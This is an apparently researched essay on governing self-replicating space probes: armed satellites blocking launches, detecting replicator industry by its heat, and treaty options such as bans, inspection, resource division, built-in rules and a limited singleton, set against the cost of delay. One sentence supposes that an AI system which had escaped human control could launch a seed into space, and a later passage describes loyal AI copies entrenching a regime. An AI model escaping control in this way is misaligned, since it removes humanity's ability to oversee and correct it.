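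Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* concludes that there may be better ways to block access. A commenter on the article proposes a dense grid of satellites armed with lasers and interceptors. Weapons fired at the satellites from the ground would have to climb against Earth's gravity, which would instead help the satellites' interceptors as they fell toward their targets.

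If something like this worked, one actor could keep all others on the planet for as long as its satellites lasted, so broad access might never arrive. People could still make rules, but only the actor in orbit could break them, and it would have little reason to accept any it disliked.

### How fast designs spread

Technology has sometimes spread very slowly. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the inventions of the Industrial Revolution have long been available in both countries. Closing a 25-fold gap takes 4.6 doublings, or about 140 years at the historical pace of roughly one doubling every 30 years, and less than five years at one doubling a year. But Mali's growth didn't speed up when Britain's did, and an actor gains nothing from a design it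 can't use, so some actors may not catch up that quickly.

Other countries have caught up quickly by copying, which Davidson regards as the best objection to his own argument. In his essay for Forethought, he points to Japan and China in the last century, and to the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers built on training methods from American companies. He also writes that a graph published when OpenAI announced its o1 model was by itself enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. A company that sells robots also can't stop buyers from taking them apart to copy the design.

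Davidson also expects trade to spread the hardware. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so even if American companies had the best AI, they would earn most by selling its services abroad. Their AI might direct workers in Germany to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next ones there. A government could forbid such sales, but it would lose a great deal of income. Davidson thinks a ban would take a determined alliance or a small group that had seized power.

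A reader's comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become rare once AI had replaced human staff, because rivals couldn't bribe an engineer or plant a spy if no person knew the secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But replacing human staff would protect the research more than the finished probes. A self-replicating probe has to carry the instructions for copying itself, so a rival that captured one might get the whole design. The builders could encrypt the instructions, but the probe would still need some way to read them.

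Having the design would matter less on Earth, where industry takes time to build. Forethought notes that whoever trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies immediately, while making millions of robots takes years. A replicator would narrow this difference because it does its own building. Small groups could then start from a seed instead of a share of the world economy. An AI system that had escaped human control could do the same if it could get one seed into space.

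Armstrong and Sandberg expect some small groups to launch to escape. Criminals or an oppressed minority would need only a few probes, and could send them in many directions so that nobody could catch them all. To prevent this, a dominant power would do best to arrive first, with "police probes" spread over most of the reachable universe. These could remain unnoticed and act only to stop unauthorized activity. A power that only wanted to keep others from launching would therefore have a reason to launch at every galaxy before anyone else could.

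## What control would require, and what waiting would cost

A power that sent police probes to every galaxy to enforce a ban on launches would itself be breaking the ban. To prevent launches without making any, people would have to watch the machines that build, power and fire the probes while those machines are still near home.

### What inspectors could see

Everything sent into space today goes up on a rocket, and rockets are easy to watch. Forethought notes that satellite makers and launch companies already check nearly every payload because they don't want it to fail. There are also few companies to watch. SpaceX launches nearly 80% of all payload, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier*. In a November 2026 interview in Forethought's *ForeWord*, researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once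 Starship is flying.

Checking rockets helps only until someone gets a working replicator off Earth, because after that they need no more rockets. The replicator could also be too small to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why the seed of a civilization would need to weigh more than about ten grams.

Once a replicator starts to build, its heat makes it detectable. Solar collectors give off about as much heat as a sunlit rock of the same width, since nearly all the light they absorb becomes heat. The table shows how large the collectors would look to an infrared telescope, and how long they would take to reach the two million square kilometres needed for cheap launches to one galaxy.

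| Collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun | Width of a rock giving off similar heat | Time left, five-year processing lag | Time left, three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 square metres | 36 metres | 22 years | 2 years |
| 1 square kilometre | 1.1 kilometres | 15 years | 17 months |
| 2,000 square kilometres | 50 kilometres | 7 years | 8 months |
| 2 million square kilometres | 1,600 kilometres | none | none |

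The solar system has far more 36-metre rocks than astronomers have catalogued, so inspectors would probably miss a new factory. They would almost certainly notice one once it gave off as much heat as a 50-kilometre asteroid. If the lag were short, however, they would then have only eight months to agree on a response and carry it out.

The launcher is the most conspicuous item. A coilgun accelerating a 35-tonne probe at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would release about 2.8 × 10^16 watts through losses, a sixth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A laser would be no easier to hide, since giving the same probe that acceleration would take at least 5 × 10^16 watts of light. Accelerating it at Earth's gravity would take a thousandth of that power, but the beam would have to stay on the probe's sail over 9,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the sail were one kilometre wide,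 this would require a lens about as wide as the Moon, or a chain of smaller ones. Rivals would want to watch any laser of this size anyway, because it could also be used as a weapon.

Replicator designs would be the hardest to detect, because a design is a file that an AI system could work on inside an ordinary data centre. Inspectors might notice nothing until somebody built a test factory. Controlling designs would mean monitoring what the world's computers do, which is far more intrusive than looking for hot objects near the Sun.

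A rule that covered only large launchers would also miss slow probes. A replicator could leave on an ordinary rocket, though at Voyager 1's speed it would take about 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. Others would have plenty of time to overtake it if they knew about it, so the inspectors would mainly need to keep a complete record of departures.

### Why the rules may have to come early

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger begins inside the solar system. A country or company that took most of its resources first could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer, so the others might see no justification for stopping it. If international law clearly forbade such a grab, they would be more likely to step in while they still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia. Better weapons helped it expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s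 and 1900, and it is still powerful largely because of that land.

They also worry that politics won't speed up as much as technology does. If technology moved ten times faster and people didn't, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In a small example they give from the COVID pandemic, American regulators didn't meet to consider the first vaccine until almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, possibly because such meetings require 15 days' notice.

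AI advisers could help with some of this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some problems for superintelligent AI to solve. But they argue that agreements to share power will work only if people start working on them before AI progress takes off. An actor has much more reason to accept fair terms when it doesn't yet know whether it will win than when it is already ahead.

Forethought's later work looks at how such a leader could block everyone else's access to space. In one scenario, the leader builds a base on the Moon and throws lunar sand into low orbits around the Earth. Getting a kilogram off the Moon takes about 2.8 megajoules, compared with 32 to lift it from the Earth's surface into orbit. But the sand would arrive too fast to stay in a low orbit. Forethought estimates that slowing it by repeated passes through the upper atmosphere would take three to six months, long enough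 for others to attack the base, and that nearly all of it would be lost on the way. Steerable craft could deliver the sand, but the plan would then need as many craft as it would from Earth. In a comment on this work for Forethought, the researcher wrote that debris matters much less than he had expected when he started.

Armed satellites may matter more. Parrack and Davidson discuss the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile defence system, and whether the United States could use its lead in launches to lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, fire lasers from the ground or strike the launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. According to Forethought, all this could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if they never race for space. If that is right, China's best chance of good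 terms is before the interceptors are in orbit.

### Five ways to hold probes back

*A temporary ban on launches beyond the solar system* would probably be the fastest to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward drafts of what became the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and it took effect in October 1967. Agreement was easier because the treaty forbade things neither side could yet do, such as claiming territory on the Moon. A ban on self-replicating probes would have the same advantage today. It would have to allow for scientific craft, since five are already on their way out of the solar system, and it would need a way to end. Everyone would prepare to launch on the day a fixed-term ban expired, but if ending the ban required all the parties to agree, one of them could keep it in place forever.

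The world could even enforce a ban physically, by filling low orbits with debris so that nobody can leave until humanity is ready. Forethought calls an agreement to do this "possible but very implausible". Air resistance pulls the finest debris down within days or months, so somebody would have to keep adding more. The debris would also destroy the satellites that inspectors rely on.

*Inspection of anything that could launch a probe* takes longer to arrange. Forethought suggests modelling checks of rocket payloads on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, and requiring anyone with a Moon base to accept surveillance of their launches, perhaps with an override. It expects this to be fairly simple because inspectors would be looking for hundreds or thousands of tonnes of debris. A 30-gram replicator would be much harder to find, and inspectors would have to rely on spotting the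 industry that grew from it.

They would also have to inspect often, because an industry that doubled every month could grow 4,000-fold between yearly visits. Only permanent sensors could track such fast growth, and accidents could destroy those near the Earth. Forethought thinks an accidental chain reaction of collisions between satellites is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion, unless operators follow the rules and get much better at avoiding and clearing debris. The debris would do little to stop rockets from leaving, but it could disable the satellites that verify agreements.

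The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison because it lets inspectors into ordinary chemical plants that could also make weapons. Negotiators in Geneva began work on it in 1980, and it took effect in 1997.

*An agreed division of resources before departure* would remove much of the reason to race. There is plenty to share, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes can reach 10 billion galaxies, more than one for every person alive. Even at half the speed of light, probes could reach 116 million, or one for every 70 people. Each probe could carry a map of who owns what, so the parties would know the borders without having to communicate across space.

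Agreeing on the shares would be harder. A country with many people would want to divide by population, and a country with a large space industry would not. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how long such an argument can last. Negotiations began in 1973 and produced a text in 1982, but the convention took effect only in 1994, after changes to the seabed mining rules that had kept most industrial countries out. The United States still hasn't joined. Dividing the shares also wouldn't limit what owners do with them.

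*Rules built into every probe* could apply in places inspectors can't reach. JordanStone, who had warned that independent settlements could doom a galactic civilization, considers remedies in a later essay, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*. One is to send the same AI to every star, so that all settlements behave predictably, and to update it centrally. Another, quoted from Jacob Watts, is to build monitors into each settlement that have little power but can warn others about a dangerous project. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest third-party "treaty bots" that could verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties even if both came to regret it.

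Builders can't finish such rules before they finish the replicator, because they would have to test that the rules survive many rounds of copying. This testing would probably run into the period when the first actors could already launch. Identical AIs would also share any mistake, and a central location for updates would give an attacker a single target. Above all, somebody still has to stop anyone from launching a probe without the rules.

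*A singleton limited to this one task* could do that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) and defined it broadly enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a single dominant AI. JordanStone's version is an enforcer that limits how much any civilization may own and is the only one allowed to exceed that limit. A council would oversee the enforcer.

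MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways a world government could form. One country or coalition could become stronger than all the others combined, or the great powers could agree to a world government to manage rapid change. The first could be quick, but the winner would decide how limited its own powers are. The second would probably take longer than any of the treaties above, since the parties would have to give up the means to resist.

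| Proposal | What it needs | Closest precedent | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban | A short treaty and a way to end it | Outer Space Treaty, 16 months | Someone launches anyway |
| Inspection | Telescopes, permanent sensors and access to sites | Chemical Weapons Convention, 17 years | Industry grows faster than inspectors respond |
| Division of resources | Agreed shares | Law of the Sea, 21 years | The leader refuses to share |
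| Rules built into probes | A finished replicator and shared tests | None | Someone leaves the rules out |
| Limited singleton | Power to stop any actor | None on this scale | It takes on other tasks |

These precedents are only a rough guide, because countries can move faster in an emergency and AI could help draft and verify a treaty. But with today's production methods, industry would take 4 to 12 years to reach the energy needed for a cheap launch to one galaxy, and with Binder's minimal solar system it could take months. If negotiations began only when transformative AI arrived, a simple ban might still be ready in time, while inspection or a division of resources would probably be late.

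The proposals also depend on one another. A ban needs inspectors to check compliance, and the inspectors need enforcement behind them because they can only report violations. A less demanding plan is to agree on a ban now and start building the telescopes, then use the time gained for the harder negotiations. This would fail if the leader used the pause to get further ahead.

### The case for restraint

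Settling more stars protects a civilization from local disasters but increases its exposure to ones that spread. JordanStone's essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. To keep the total risk below 1% a century for a disaster that destroys everyone, each system would have to keep its own chance of starting one below about one in ten trillion a century.

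One example is vacuum decay. If empty space isn't in its most stable state, a violent enough experiment might start a bubble of more stable space that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could see it coming or defend against it. JordanStone puts the chance that this is physically possible at 50%, and is certain that it would end a galactic civilization. He gives hostile self-replicating machines a 75% chance of being able to end one. These numbers are guesses, and in the later essay he says his estimate that any such hazard is real and can destroy a galactic civilization ranges from 20% to 70% "depending on the day".

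The risks multiply only if the settlements act independently. JordanStone thinks one of the strongest replies to his own argument is that advanced civilizations might all reach similar moral views, or at least agree not to run experiments that could destroy everything. Another reply is that a large civilization does far more research than any small group within it, so it would probably discover the danger first and could ban the experiment. But it might discover the danger only after the probes had left, and the ban could then reach them no faster than light.

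Sandberg's worry about groups that lose contact becomes more serious with time. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), the expansion of space will eventually separate all groups of galaxies that gravity doesn't bind to each other. In about 100 billion years, the Local Group will be entirely cut off. No message, inspector or police force could then travel between groups, so the only rules in force would be those each settlement had brought with it or made for itself.

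In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord goes further than asking for safe probes. He proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself, then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only then begin to create it. People could still settle the solar system during the long reflection, but they would put off anything they couldn't undo, and sending self-replicating probes to other galaxies is a clear example. The proposal depends on people using the time well. They might instead stop thinking about the question, or a government might announce that it had found the answer.

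### The case against it

Rules on launches to other galaxies may not bind anyone if they are made before such launches are possible. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for activity in space, are not legally binding, and China and Russia have declined to sign. An opinion article in The Space Review notes that changing a treaty requires agreement among states, and argues that America's rivals would never consent to rules based on freedom and innovation. Its author would prefer that the United States and its partners add detail to the existing principles through their own laws. That could be quicker, but a ban on launches would achieve little if it left out China.

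The Moon Agreement of 1979 is another warning. It declares the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Early rules can also be bad. In *Space governance*, Moorhouse (2022) says one of the field's goals is to avoid premature decisions that later generations can't change. JordanStone agrees that any detailed plan made now is very likely to be poor, and expects superintelligent AI to replace it if people learn to make such AI safe. He considers making AI safe more urgent than his own plans for the galaxy.

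A ban that depends on trust also favours those who break it. Suppose each actor able to launch has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the ban in any year. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 3% with three actors and 63% with a hundred. A ban can therefore work well while only great powers can launch, but fail soon after access becomes broad, even if nobody becomes less trustworthy. Those who obeyed the ban might still be able to overtake a rogue probe, but only if they had a faster one ready.

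Preventing every violation would take much stronger control, such as an enforcer that monitors communications, draws borders and destroys any civilization that grows too large. JordanStone admits that such an enforcer is "in deep tension with free will". It could also become corrupt, change its aims or start the disaster it was meant to prevent. He also considers having many civilizations join forces against any that breaks the limit, but with billions of civilizations, some would probably combine their resources and ignore the limit.

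Limiting a singleton to one task is difficult because the task requires so much power. An authority able to stop any actor from building a launcher near the Sun could also stop that actor from building anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI could make such power permanent. A regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies, so each generation would be as loyal as the last. A world government's constitution might last for an extremely long time, because AI could preserve it and the government would have no rival states.

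An enforcer would be less dangerous if it could act only with the consent of several rivals, had no weapons beyond those needed to disable a launcher, and lost its powers unless its members renewed them. These limits would also make it slower, so it would work best against large, visible launchers, which take a long time to build, and worst against a small probe on an ordinary rocket.

### What a pause would cost

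While people wait, the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach. Ord, who wrote *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) about these limits, puts the present one at 16.5 billion light-years, and it shrinks by about one light-year a year. The number of galaxies within it depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is

3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

or about one part in 5.5 billion. For probes that coast at half the speed of light, the reachable region is smaller but shrinks by nearly the same share each year. The last column of the table shows how much a pause would have to improve the chance of a good outcome to make up for the galaxies lost.

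| Length of pause | Lost from 10 billion galaxies, near the speed of light | Lost from 116 million galaxies, half the speed of light | Improvement that repays the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18 | 0.2 | 1 in 550 million |
| 100 years | 180 | 2 | 1 in 55 million |
| 1,000 years | 1,800 | 20 | 1 in 5.5 million |

Waiting also wastes starlight. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of delay uses up about one ten-billionth of its lifetime. That is roughly half the share of galaxies lost each year.

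Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the loss from delay sound far larger, but concludes that safety matters far more than speed. He calculates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses the chance of at least 100 trillion human lives, because stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. But resources that last for billions of years lose only a tiny share of their value in a delay of decades, while a disaster that ended humanity would lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure is about 55 million years if only the loss of galaxies is counted.

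The two arguments lead to the same conclusion because both rest on comparing a small share of the future with the whole of it. Both also depend on the assumption that the future's value grows in proportion to the resources people can use. Someone who cares only about a civilization whose parts can stay in contact would lose even less by waiting. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* notes that such a civilization has little to gain beyond the largest group of galaxies that gravity will hold together, and the expansion of space won't carry those away.

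Bostrom also considers people who care only about those already alive. Speed matters more to them, because new technology could greatly lengthen and improve the lives of people living now. But a ban on leaving the solar system wouldn't delay medicine, and it would leave people nearly all the Sun's energy. The ban would hurt them only if the authorities enforced it by slowing AI or industry as a whole.

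The same arithmetic can count against a pause. Suppose there were a one in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill everyone in the solar system but spare a settlement around another star. Over 1,000 years that adds up to about 1%, roughly 55,000 times the share of galaxies lost by waiting that long. A pause that led to a permanent tyranny could be just as bad. Because waiting loses so small a share of galaxies, the case for it depends almost entirely on whether people would be safer at the end of the pause than at the start.
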